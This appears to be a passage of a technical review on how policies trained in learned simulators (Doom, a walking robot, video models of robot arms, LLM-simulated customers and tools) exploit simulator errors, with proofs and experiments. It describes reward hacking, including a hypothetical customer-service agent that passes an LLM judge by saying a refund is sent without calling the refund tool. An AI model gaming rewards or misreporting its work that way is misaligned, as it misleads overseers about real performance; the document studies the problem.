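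The loss comes when the simulator is less accurate for some policies than for others. Suppose the company compares ten careful policies, worth 10 points each, with 100 bold ones that leave the recorded routes and are worth 8. The simulator scores the careful policies exactly, but its errors on the bold ones are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest simulated score among the bold policies will average about 13 points, so the company almost always chooses a bold policy and loses 2 points on every trip. Bold policies win because the simulator's large errors give them more chances of a very high score, even though it isn't biased in their favour.

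To correct for this, Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior estimate. Suppose that before running the simulator, the company expected a new policy to be worth 9 points, give or take 1. If both uncertainties are normal, a score with an error of 2 points gets a weight of $1^2/(1^2+2^2)=0.2$. The bold policy's winning score of 13 becomes $9+0.2\times(13-9)=9.8$, while a careful policy's exact score of 10 doesn't change, so the careful policy now ranks first. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities. The company would need to know how large the simulator's errors are for policies that leave the recorded routes, and its traces contain little or no data for estimating this.

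### Why gradients search harder than a list

Most training algorithms do not pick from a list. They start with one policy, usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers, and change all of these numbers a little at a time. The *gradient* of the simulated value gives the direction of change that would raise it fastest. It is the sum of two gradients:

$$\nabla J_{\hat P}(\pi)=\nabla J_P(\pi)+\nabla\big(J_{\hat P}(\pi)-J_P(\pi)\big).$$

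The first part improves the policy in the real system, and the second increases the value gap. The algorithm receives only their sum, so it cannot follow the first part without the second.

Following the gradient exploits a simulator's errors far more effectively than trying policies at random. Suppose, as an invented example, that a policy has 10,000 parameters, and that a small nudge to any one of them leaves the real value unchanged but moves the simulated value by one unit, up or down depending on the direction of the nudge. If we nudge every parameter in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and the total change has a standard deviation of 100 units. The best of 1,000 random attempts raises the simulated value by about 320 units, and the best of ten billion by about 640. The gradient gives the right direction for every parameter, so a single step raises it by 10,000. In Singh's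 robot study, each policy went through 500 updates, with each update starting from the result of the last.

Real training is less efficient than this, because errors in different directions are not independent and many reinforcement learning algorithms can only estimate the gradient. These algorithms add randomness to the policy's actions, run many rollouts, and make the actions that scored well more likely. Other methods differentiate through the simulator, which is possible when it is a neural network. Zidan and colleagues describe these methods as potentially very efficient but more vulnerable to errors in the model, since its internal structure directly shapes the updates. They conclude that one cannot judge a world model separately from the method that learns a policy in it.

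Some evidence from *planners* suggests that using gradients need not make exploitation of a simulator's errors worse. Planners optimise the next few actions inside the simulator, carry out the first one, observe the result and plan again, rather than training a lasting policy. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) warns that optimisers find inputs for which a learned model falsely predicts high returns or complete safety. It compares a gradient-based planner with two that sample action sequences at random, on two tasks where a simulated robot must reach goals without touching hazards. All three used world models learned from recorded data. The gradient-based planner started from a plan produced by a small sampling planner. In the main comparison, the three planners had equal computing time, and the two sampling planners drew 128 times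 as many sequences as the small one. The gradient-based planner broke the safety rule less often, though not by a statistically significant margin, and achieved significantly higher reward when planning 20 or 30 steps ahead. It was much less safe without the sampled starting plan.

Younger protected his world model by limiting how sharply the networks' outputs could change and by training the estimate of long-term value only on actions found in the data. His results are therefore weak evidence of what gradients do in an unprotected simulator. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which also plans with gradients, found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging a two-link pendulum upright, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the planner looking only a short way ahead and correcting itself after every real observation. A policy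 updated hundreds of times in a frozen simulator gets no such corrections until someone runs it in the target system.

### Almost every wrong simulator misranks some policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that when the set of policies is large, a simulator that is wrong about some transitions nearly always has a value inversion somewhere, like the one between the ramp and the kerb route. If the simulator still ranked all policies correctly, training in it would lead to the right policy despite its errors.

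The theorem excludes trivial transition rules and pairs of equivalent rules. A rule is *trivial* if every policy has the same value under it. Two rules are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order, including ties. A simulator can be wrong and still be equivalent to the target system, like the one that leaves out the static on a television screen. In every other case, the theorem guarantees at least one value inversion, provided that the set of policies contains an *open subset*. This means that for some policy in the set, all sufficiently similar policies are in it too, so one can make any combination of small changes to that policy's action probabilities, in any state, without leaving the set.

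By definition, two rules that are not equivalent disagree about some pair of policies, but the disagreement could be only a tie under one rule and a small difference under the other. The theorem shows that a simulator that makes mistakes of this kind must also strictly reverse the order of some pair of policies.

The proof compares gradients. Suppose a policy has two adjustable settings. In the target system, raising the first adds value at a rate of 3 and raising the second at a rate of 1, so the gradient is $(3,1)$. In the simulator the gradient is $(1,3)$. Raising the first setting slightly and lowering the second by the same amount increases the real value at a rate of $3-1=2$ and decreases the simulated value at the same rate. The policies produced by this change and by its opposite form a value inversion.

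Such a direction exists whenever the two gradients are nonzero and do not point in the same direction. The remaining possibility is that they point in the same direction at every policy in the open subset. Any small change to the policy that leaves the real value the same then also leaves the simulated value the same, and any small change that raises one raises the other. The paper extends this to all policies by using the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. For such functions, gradients that line up throughout a small region must line up everywhere. The two rules therefore rank all policies identically, which makes them equivalent, and that case was already set aside.

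Restricting training to good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem still applies to the set of all policies within some small margin of the best. It also applies to the set of policies that take one action almost all the time in each state. It does not apply to a short list of policies, which contains no open subset, so the matching rankings of Xiaomi's six driving policies do not contradict it. A neural network with fewer parameters than the system has states cannot represent every small change to a policy, so its policies may not contain an open subset. The gradient argument still applies to the network's parameters, so if the real and simulated gradients point in different directions at any setting of them, there is an inversion nearby.

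### An inversion need not ruin training

The theorem proves that an inversion exists, but not that it is large or that training will reach it. If the two gradients are only 10 degrees apart, an inversion exists nearby, but a small step along the simulator's gradient still gives 98% of the real improvement from the best step of the same length. Training makes the policy perform worse in reality only when the gradients are more than 90 degrees apart.

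A policy can begin to exploit a simulator's errors late in training, after a period of real progress. Suppose a delivery robot's true value at a cruising speed of $x$ metres a second is $10-(x-1)^2$ points, but the simulator underestimates braking distances and gives $10-(x-3)^2$. Training starts at half a metre a second and raises the speed a little at a time. Both values rise until the robot reaches 1 metre a second. Between 1 and 3 metres a second, the simulator's value keeps rising to 10 while the true value falls to 6.

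| Cruising speed (m/s) | Value in the simulator | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 9.75 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 |

Up to 1 metre a second, the simulated and true values both rise. Above that speed, the simulated value keeps rising while the true value falls, so the simulator's scores don't show the decline. The simulator ranked speeds between 1 and 3 metres a second in the wrong order from the beginning, but this would not have harmed a company that stopped training early.

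The paper acknowledges that small, rare inversions are unlikely to matter for safety. Its result about near-best policies is also less serious than it sounds if "best" refers to the target system, because choosing the wrong policy among those within 0.1 points of the true best loses at most 0.1 points. The inversions that matter are among policies that look nearly best in the simulator, because training selects from these and their true values can be far apart.

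### A wrong simulator compared with a wrong reward

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves a one-way connection between wrong predictions and wrong goals. Given a value inversion between two policies, one can always construct a faulty reward that would reverse the same two policies in the target system, without any simulator. Let $\pi$ be the truly better policy and $\pi'$ the one that the simulator prefers. The faulty reward is the difference between their real visit frequencies:

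$$R'(s,a)=d_P^{\pi'}(s,a)-d_P^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The reward $R'(s,a)$ is positive for state-action pairs that $\pi'$ visits more often than $\pi$, and negative for those it visits less often. For the delivery robot, it would reward driving off the kerb and penalise using the ramp. Under this reward $\pi'$ beats $\pi$ by $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}R'(s,a)^2$, which is positive because a sum of squares is positive unless every term is zero.

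The converse fails because some differences between rewards cannot be reproduced by an error in predicting transitions. Suppose one reward gives 1 point for every left turn and another gives 1 point for every right turn. They rank the policies "always turn left" and "always turn right" in opposite orders. If the first reward is the correct one, no error in predicting transitions can reverse its ranking of these two policies, since each turn earns the same points wherever it leads.

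The proof is less informative than the result may suggest, because the faulty reward does not depend on the simulator at all. The same construction works for any two policies with different true values. The equality for the value gap in the previous section gives a closer connection. Adding the policy's true value to both sides produces

$$J_{\hat P}(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d_P^{\pi}(s,a)\,\big[R(s,a)+\gamma\,e(s,a)\big].$$

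A policy's simulated value is therefore the value it would have in the target system if a bonus of $\gamma e(s,a)$ were added to the correct reward at every step. The bonus is positive where the simulator is too optimistic. An ordinary faulty reward function is a fixed formula that someone can inspect, but $e$ depends on the simulator's estimate of the policy's future rewards, so the bonus changes as the policy changes.

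### The safe horizon

Since inversions are nearly unavoidable, the paper also addresses when one can rule out large ones. Let $c$ be the tolerance, in units of reward. A simulator fails the test if some policy is better than another by more than $c$ in the target system but worse by more than $c$ in the simulator. Rewards again lie between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is the largest share of probability that the simulator misplaces for any state and action.

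The *effective horizon* is $h=1/(1-\gamma)$, the total weight that discounting gives to all steps together. With $\gamma=0.99$ it is 100. In terms of $h$ and $\delta$, Lobel and Parr's bound on the value gap of any policy is

$$B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

If two policies fail the test, the simulator must overrate one relative to the other by more than $2c$ in total. Each policy can contribute at most $B$ to this, so $B$ must be greater than $c$. Turning this around, there are no inversions larger than $c$ as long as $B\le c$. Solving $B=c$ for $h$ gives the longest horizon with this guarantee:

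$$H(c,\delta)=\frac{(1+c)+\sqrt{(1-c)^2+4c/\delta}}{2}.$$

If the tolerance is 1, which is the most a policy can earn in one step, and the worst-case error is 0.01, the square root is $\sqrt{400}=20$ and the safe horizon is $(2+20)/2=11$. With an error of 0.0001, the safe horizon is $(2+200)/2=101$. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. The paper also offers a simpler, slightly stricter rule, which is that the effective horizon should be less than $\sqrt{c/\delta}$.

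At ten commands a second, 11 steps are about one second of driving and 101 steps are about ten. The food delivery lasts roughly 20,000 steps. For an effective horizon of that length and a tolerance of 200 points, which is 1% of the largest possible value, the formula implies that the worst-case error can be at most about one in two million. This strict limit is one reason to train on short rollouts, although shorter rollouts cause other problems.

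No better guarantee is possible from $\delta$ alone. The paper's example resembles Lobel and Parr's two-state system, but it has two actions, only one of which can lead out of the rewarded state. The simulator swaps the two actions, so with $\delta=0.01$ and an effective horizon of 100, it also swaps their values of 100 and about 50.

Most simulators will do better than this worst case. The paper compares the bound with actual inversions in three-state systems, using policies with a single adjustable setting and an effective horizon of 10. For one pair of transition rules, $\delta$ was 0.64 and the bound allowed inversions of up to 8.52, but the largest was 4.35. For another pair, $\delta$ was 0.81 and the bound was 8.79, but the largest inversion was only 0.66. A larger worst-case error can therefore produce a much smaller inversion, depending on where the error is.

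A more basic difficulty in applying the formula to a physical robot is that both the formula and the theorem assume finitely many states and actions, whereas a robot's position can vary continuously. Many learned simulators predict a single next position. If the robot ends up a tenth of a millimetre away, the predicted and actual distributions don't overlap, so the misplaced share is 1, just as it would be for an error of ten metres. One can divide the street into small cells and count only errors that cross between cells, but $\delta$ then depends on the size of the cells.

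Even in a system with few states, traces cannot establish $\delta$, because $\delta$ is a maximum over every situation and action. For a single situation and action, it takes about 300 trials without a fall to conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of falling is at most 1%, and about 30,000 to conclude that it is at most 0.01%. The company would need that many trials for every combination, including driving off the kerb, which its driver never did. If the simulator is completely wrong about that action, then $\delta=1$, and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is two steps, however accurate the simulator is everywhere else.

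## Experiments with policies trained in learned robot and game simulators

Almost every wrong simulator contains value inversions, but only experiments can show whether training reaches them and how much they hurt performance in the target system. To measure simulator exploitation, an experimenter trains a policy in the simulator, records the simulator's predicted result, and runs the policy in the target system. Many published experiments do only part of this. Some test a simulator on actions that nobody optimised in it, which can reveal prediction errors that a policy might later exploit, but not exploitation itself. Researchers call results inside a learned simulator *imagined* results.

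### An agent that stopped the monsters from firing

The best-known case is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained an agent in a learned model of one room of the shooting game Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the other side of the room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

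Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random. One network compressed each image into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The policy had only 1,088 parameters. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted them to make the agent survive as long as possible in the predicted game, without using the real game.

In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish, which the real game does not allow. The policy also received the predicting network's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The policy could therefore learn movements that pushed this memory into states where no fireballs appeared.

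Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by adding randomness. The network predicts a probability distribution over the next image, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how widely the simulator samples from it. They trained policies at five temperatures and tested them over 100 games in the real environment. The numbers after ± measure the spread between games.

| Temperature | Imagined score | Score in the real game |
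|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the simulator predicted that the agent would survive more than 2,000 steps, but it survived fewer than 200 in the real game, about as long as an agent moving at random. At 1.15 the agent survived 174 steps longer than predicted, because the added randomness made the simulated game harder than the real one and its flaws harder to exploit. At 1.30 the simulated game was so hard that the agent learned less. The imagined scores fall steadily as the temperature rises, so anyone choosing by them would have picked 0.10, the worst of the five settings. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the agents in the real game to find that 1.15 was the best.

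At a temperature of 0.10, the simulator stays so close to its most likely prediction that the monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. Nearly every policy then scores close to the maximum, so training doesn't favor one that dodges. This would explain why the result looks like random play. The large gap at 0.10 is therefore not really exploitation. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case, since they depended on how the agent moved, but Ha and Schmidhuber describe that policy without giving its scores.

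The same method worked or failed depending on one setting, so two later accounts of the experiment can sound contradictory though both are correct. The conference version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), reports the successful transfer, with 1,092 steps. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the vanishing fireballs under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

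### A walking robot and ten recordings without a fall

The Doom simulator learned from random play, which includes plenty of mistakes. Singh's audit is closer to the delivery company's situation, because his recordings show only competent behaviour. He examined the Robotic World Model, which Li, Krause and Hutter published in 2025. They released their code, one trained copy of the simulator and a recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking. Singh rebuilt the simulator's network and checked that it reproduced the original's outputs exactly. He then trained new simulators on the recording and used the released code to train policies in them.

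He had neither a real ANYmal nor the hardware to run the physics software behind the recording, so he tested the policies in his own physics model, which they had not encountered during training. As a precondition, he required that a finished walking policy from the original paper also walk in his model. With that policy, the robot fell in 1 of 80 episodes, so a good policy can at least keep the robot upright in his model.

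The three policies mentioned earlier that fell in every test episode come from his pilot study. They were trained in rebuilt simulators and had imagined returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. The policy trained in the released copy had an imagined return of 2.07 and fell in 10% of episodes. Choosing the policy with the highest imagined return would therefore have meant choosing one that fell in every episode.

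The imagined returns are not fully comparable because they come from four different simulators, so they do not amount to a value inversion. The original method also subtracts a penalty from the reward when the simulator is uncertain, and the three rebuilt simulators had no such penalty. This could account for some of the difference in imagined return, and the penalty may also have kept the fourth policy closer to familiar behaviour. Even so, the policies trained in the rebuilt simulators had good predicted returns but could not stay upright.

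Singh then looked for the cause. A separate network in each simulator predicts whether the robot has fallen, but the recording it learned from contained no falls. At most one of 512 imagined episodes (0.2%) ended in a fall. When Singh gave the simulators the true history leading up to falls in the physics model, they predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in only 0 to 12% of cases. A policy could therefore put the simulated robot in a position from which ANYmal would topple and still collect reward for following its speed command.

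The failed policies' imagined states and commands also lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded training data than those of the original authors' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released copy. The task may explain some of this distance. During training, the robot has to follow many combinations of speed and turning rate, and only 12.8% of these are close to one of the 21 in the recording, so even a policy that followed them correctly would have had to leave the data. But Singh used the same training settings with the released copy, and that policy stayed much closer, so the task is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

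The missing falls are not a complete explanation either, because the released copy also failed to predict all eight falls of its own policy in Singh's test. It had probably learned from far more data, since the original paper reports using 6 million recorded steps and the released recording has only 10,000. This may have made its predictions of ordinary movement more reliable in unusual positions, so that its policy had less to gain from strange behaviour.

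Singh tried to test this by generating 6 million steps in his physics model, including heavy noise and random movements. Policies trained in simulators fitted to these data did not walk either. He attributes part of the failure to his own mistakes. He scaled the robot's state differently from the original paper, which gave too little weight to features such as body tilt, and his training got through only about a tenth of the data, or a fifth in a longer run. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether recordings with falls would solve the problem.

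Across the audit, Singh trained policies in 33 simulators. Only eight produced policies that walked, and all eight were the released copy or slightly altered versions of it. Many altered versions that failed to produce walking policies predicted the next step more accurately than the released copy did.

The evidence comes from one independent researcher, who studied one robot and one gait on flat ground without testing on hardware. No other group has reproduced it. The pilot is also small, and results vary between training runs. In the main study, policies from the released copy fell in 37% of episodes, not 10%. The simulators also learned from one physics program, but Singh tested the policies in another, which has a simpler model of the motors. Differences between these programs may explain some of the value gap. It is hard to attribute most of the gap to them, though, because two other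 policies trained without his physics model mostly stayed upright in it.

### How a generated film can show a grasp that fails

ANYmal's simulator predicts 45 numbers that describe the robot's body. For robot arms, many recent simulators generate video instead. An *action-conditioned video model* takes the latest camera images and the next few motor commands, and predicts the next images. The policy is usually a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns images and a written instruction into motor commands. It receives the generated images and outputs the next commands, while another network estimates from the images whether the robot has completed the task.

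Suppose an arm reaches for a cup and closes its gripper a centimetre too far to the left. A real cup would tip over, but the video model may generate a film in which the arm lifts it. In the recordings, the cup nearly always rises after the gripper closes, and a centimetre is only a few pixels. The judge correctly classifies the film as showing a lifted cup, so the policy receives a full reward for a grasp that would fail in reality. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls such a mismatch a *hallucination* and shows an example in which the generated grasp succeeds but the executed one fails. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that a policy trained on these films can learn to exploit the video model's biases instead of learning actions that work.

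The judge can also make mistakes. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that classifies the current images without using the robot's commands or earlier images. Once the network detects success, the reward stays, so one false detection in an imagined attempt of 256 frames is enough to reward a failure. If the judge were wrong about one frame in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly reward about 23% of failed attempts. Real mistakes will cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so the figure should be lower, but longer attempts still create more opportunities for error.

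Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how well a learned robot simulator recognises failure. They took successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a simulated set of tabletop tasks, and changed the commands partway through, for example by weakening the grip or opening the gripper too early. They then ran the changed commands to see which attempts failed. The model generates video and predicts a value for the robot's success, and they counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. On 484 verified failures in one group of tasks, the model predicted success about 80% of the time. Its values were also no better than chance at separating failures from successes.

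The model was therefore largely insensitive to the changed commands, which is a different fault from optimism. In another group of tasks, it predicted success for only 2.5% of the failures, but it also predicted failure for more than 99% of the successes. Counting only false successes would have made it look very accurate. A policy cannot learn which actions to choose from a model that gives good and bad actions nearly the same value, and what the policy does learn may depend on small errors in those values.

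Xu and colleagues also tested a video model on a real arm that had to pick up and place a cup. They compared the final generated image with images from a successful and a failed attempt, and counted the model as predicting success if its image was closer to the successful one. After further training on successful demonstrations alone, the model predicted success for 27 of 30 failed attempts. Two models whose further training included executed failures did so for 10 and 12 of the 30. Xu and colleagues did not optimise a policy against the faulty predictions, so the 80% and the 27 out of 30 measure prediction errors on chosen test actions, not exploitation.

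The same bias can show up in success rates. *DreamTrue* (2026) gave video models the actions of four policies on three two-armed tasks and asked people to judge the resulting videos. The true outcomes came from a physics simulation. For a baseline model, the line of best fit predicts a judged success rate of 8.7% when the true rate is zero, but the overestimate almost disappears when the true rate is near 100%. The baseline's videos showed completed tasks after failed grasps, which mainly inflates the success rates of weak policies because they fail most often. This is a problem for training because weak policies have the most to learn and will get the most false rewards. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

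### Success rates of policies that did not train in the simulator

A video simulator can still be useful for comparing policies. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between imagined and real success rates for three fixed policies on four tasks. Before using their simulator for reinforcement learning, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 for two policies on each of three tasks, with 120 real and 120 imagined attempts per policy and task.

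Predicted success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with the real ones. If a simulator added 20 points to every real success rate, the correlation would still be perfect. *ViTacWorld* (2026), which simulates touch as well as vision, reports a correlation of 0.86 over 12 combinations of task and policy. Its predicted success rates were 9 points too low on average, and the error was 26 points for one policy that peels cucumbers. Hallucinated grasps make predictions too high, but these were too low on average, so video simulators are not always too optimistic.

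These correlations also mix differences between tasks with differences between policies. Pressing a button is easier than folding a towel, and a simulator that predicts this will get a good correlation even if it cannot predict which of two policies folds towels better. A developer choosing a policy needs to compare policies on the same task. The *WoVR+* experiment tested two policies on each of three tasks, so it contains only three such comparisons.

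Policies trained on demonstrations also tend to behave like the demonstrators, so a simulator fitted to similar data has a fair chance of predicting their results. Its predictions may no longer hold after a policy trains in the simulator, because thousands of simulated attempts will have changed the policy's behavior.

### Policies optimised in video simulators

Some policies do improve in the real world after training in generated video. *World4RL* (2025) trained policies in a learned simulator for six real robot-arm tasks. Its data for each task included 50 human demonstrations, 50 attempts by an earlier policy and 50 by a random policy, so the data covered far more than expert behaviour. After training in the simulator without further real attempts, the policies succeeded in 93.3% of real trials, with 20 trials per task, and did significantly better than policies that only imitated demonstrations.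 Exploitation did not prevent useful learning in this case, but we cannot tell from the real success rate alone how much better the policies appeared in the simulator than they were on the real arm.

Zhou and colleagues trained a single policy for six tasks on a real two-armed robot, including standing up a fallen bottle, stacking cups and folding a towel. The policy first learned from 100 demonstrations per task. It then made 120 real attempts at each task, and the researchers used these 720 attempts to train the video simulator and the judges. They then trained the policy by reinforcement learning for 50 updates of 512 imagined attempts each, or 25,600 in total. The robot collected no more real data during this stage.

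The average real success rate rose from 39.2% to 55.8%, with improvement on all six tasks. Each task had 20 trials, so total successes rose from 47 to 67 out of 120. This increase is unlikely to be chance, although the results for individual tasks are much less certain. The recordings came from the policy that was about to be trained and included its failures, so they cover its early behaviour better than recordings of flawless demonstrations would.

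Measuring how much exploitation occurred would also require the same policies' success rates in the simulator. Suppose, as an invented example, that the simulator predicted 45% before training and 80% afterwards, while the real rates were 39% and 56%. The value gap would have grown from 6 to 24 points, so about half of the predicted 35-point improvement would be missing in reality. A policy can therefore improve in reality while also exploiting the simulator a lot. The correlation of 0.97 doesn't show how much exploitation occurred, because it was measured before reinforcement learning.

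*WoVR+* offers another way to judge how much simulator errors harm a policy. On two tasks in RoboTwin, a physics simulation that serves here as the target system, Zhou and colleagues started with the same policy and changed only the environment in which it trained. The table gives success rates in RoboTwin from 256 random starting positions.

| Training environment | Adjusting a bottle | Ringing a bell |
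|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| Ctrl-World, an earlier video simulator | 76.6% | 78.5% |
| *WoVR*, adapted to three cameras | 83.2% | 90.6% |
| *WoVR+* | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| RoboTwin itself, with no limit on trials | 94.5% | 98.8% |

All three video simulators led to some improvement, and the best came within about 3 and 5 points of training in the target system on the two tasks. When limited to the same number of trials as the video simulators, training in RoboTwin reached only 68.8% on the bottle and 79.3% on the bell. Training in an imperfect simulator can thus work better than direct training when data is limited. Both tasks are short, however, and errors have more time to accumulate in longer ones.

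Exploration during training can also push a simulator outside its data. The policy in *WoVR+* issues commands in short sequences, and training adds random variation to find improvements. If each command is varied independently, the arm jerks back and forth, which is rare in recordings. Zhou and colleagues instead shifted all commands in a sequence together. After 50 updates, the success rate on the bottle task was 91.8% with the shared shift and 74.2% with independent changes. They argue that jerky commands make hallucinations worse. This is plausible, but jerky exploration might also hinder learning in a perfect simulator, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

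The longest task in the study was packing a phone into a box, a four-stage task that takes about 70 seconds. Zhou and colleagues replayed recorded commands in the video simulator, starting either from the beginning of the task or from a real image taken at the start of a stage. In the full-length replays, objects drifted or disappeared, and the simulator increasingly overestimated how often the robot completed the later stages. The shorter replays stayed closer to what had happened. This is prediction drift rather than exploitation, because no policy chose the recorded commands for their simulated reward. But a policy trained on the long rollouts would be rewarded for the same false successes.

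Before training in the simulator, the policy packed the phone in 6 of 20 real trials. Training on rollouts of the whole task, with a reward only for a fully packed phone, raised this to 10 of 20. When rollouts instead started equally often at each of the four stages and had separate rewards, the policy succeeded in 15 of 20. The increase from 6 to 15 is convincing, but the difference between 10 and 15 could be chance. Drift made the long rollouts less reliable, but they were still of some use.

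One version of the training appears to have made the policy worse at the last stage, closing the lid. Before training, the policy closed the lid in 6 of the 7 trials that reached this stage, compared with 4 of 18 afterwards. In this version, rollouts started at each stage only as often as the policy normally reached it, so the last stage got less practice, which Zhou and colleagues believe caused the result. Exploitation could also have caused it. The policy's success rate at closing the lid in the simulator would help to tell the two explanations apart. A high rate would mean that the simulator was rewarding attempts that fail in reality, while a low one would suggest that the policy had lost the skill through lack of practice.

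## Simulated users and software environments built from language models

Many of the policies that companies now train are language-model agents that answer customers, call tools and operate websites. Nearly everything these agents encounter is text, so another language model can imitate it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a simulator a text world model. It takes the current state and an action and returns the next state as text, such as a web page, a tool's output or a user's reply.

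The robot simulators in the previous section learned from recordings of the systems they simulated. Developers of text simulators often skip this step and instead describe the role to a general-purpose language model in a prompt, so they may have no recordings of the target system and no held-out error to report.

### A model in the role of a customer

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has tasks for an airline and an online shop. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, describe how it works. A language model receives written instructions about the customer it has to play, for example someone who needs a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, with any constraints on the booking. The agent cannot see these instructions. The model writes an opening message, the agent replies or calls a tool, and the model then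 reads the conversation and writes the customer's next message. It has to keep track of what the customer wants, what it has already revealed and whether the agent has solved the problem.

Only the customer is simulated. The bookings are in an ordinary database, and the agent's tools are ordinary programs that change it. At the end, another program compares the database with the expected result and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

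A chat assistant's success can't be checked against a database, so a language model often has to judge it as well as simulate the user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants this way. The prompt for their simplest simulated user contains the user's goal and the conversation so far. It instructs the model to summarize the assistant's current answer, think about what to say next, and then write the message. The model is also told to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes, and end the chat once the goal is met or the assistant can't help further. Two other language models then read the whole conversation and score it from 0 to 10.

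### A model in the role of a tool or a website

In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025), a language model replaces the software too. Their system, Simia, uses OpenAI's o4-mini as the simulator during reinforcement learning. The simulator's prompt contains descriptions of the tools, the format of their outputs, the interaction so far and one example of a completed task. When the agent calls a tool, o4-mini writes what the tool might return.

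In one example, the agent asks for a customer's details, but the simulator, o4-mini, has no customer records. The model reasons it can fill the missing fields with plausible data and produces an email address, a street address, a date of birth and a credit card. These details exist only in the transcript, and the model has to keep later answers consistent with them. It also judges whether the agent succeeded when the task ends.

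*LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents UI-Simulator, which uses a language model to generate web pages and phone screens. If the agent types "sneakers" into a shop's search box, the model writes a one-line overview of the next screen, such as a page of search results for sneakers. It then drafts the contents in plain language and converts the draft into a structured list of buttons, links and text with positions on the screen. Ordinary code handles actions with predictable results, such as scrolling.

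These systems leave different parts of the job to language models:

| System | Simulated by a language model | Who decides that the task succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | the customer | a program that checks the database |
| Chat training by Suh and colleagues | the user | two other language models |
| Simia's reinforcement learning | the tools and their data | the same language model |
| UI-Simulator | most changes of screen | the agent exploring the screens, which stops when it considers the task done |

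### Ways to gain without doing the job

Suppose the delivery company trains an agent to handle complaints, using language models to simulate the customers and the software and to judge the agent's performance. The agent could earn rewards in this simulator that it would not earn in real use.

A simulated customer might give the order number, the address and the delivery date in the first message, so an agent that never learned to ask for them would still succeed. If the agent looked up the wrong order number, a simulated tool with no list of orders could invent an order that fits the complaint, and the agent would have no reason to check the number.

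An agent could also benefit if the simulator loses track of changes to the data. For example, if the agent spends a customer's only voucher on one parcel and the simulator doesn't record this, the agent can spend the voucher again on a second parcel, which the real software would reject. And if a language model judges success from the transcript, an agent might pass by writing "your refund is on its way" without calling the refund tool.

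UI-Simulator could produce such a false gain because it can always supply search results. Wang and colleagues note that searches on real test sites often find nothing, which spoils the recorded run, and they present the simulator's behavior as an advantage because it yields more usable training data. But an agent rewarded in such a simulator would have little reason to choose its search terms well or to learn what to do when a search finds nothing.

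### An easy simulator and an exploited one

An over-helpful customer raises success rates even if nobody trains an agent against it. This is a bias in evaluation, whereas exploitation comes from training. One can tell them apart by measuring the value gap before and after training. If $\pi_0$ is the agent before training and $\pi_1$ the agent afterwards, the change in the gap is

$$\big[J_{\hat P}(\pi_1)-J_P(\pi_1)\big]-\big[J_{\hat P}(\pi_0)-J_P(\pi_0)\big],$$

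which equals the gain in the simulator minus the gain in the target system. The table uses invented success rates.

| | Simulated success, before and after | Success with people, before and after | Value gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy simulator | 78%, 88% | 64%, 74% | 14 points, 14 points |
| Exploited simulator | 64%, 88% | 64%, 66% | 0 points, 22 points |

In the first row, the simulator's forecasts are always 14 points too high, but the agent improves as much with people as it does in simulation. In the second row, the simulator was accurate for the original agent, so a check before training would have found nothing wrong, yet 22 of the 24 points gained in simulation do not appear with people.

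An easy simulator can also make training less useful without being exploited. If the simulated customer always volunteers the order number, an agent that asks for it earns no more reward than one that doesn't. Training then gives the agent no reason to learn to ask, which it will need to do with real customers.

### 451 people and 31 simulated customers

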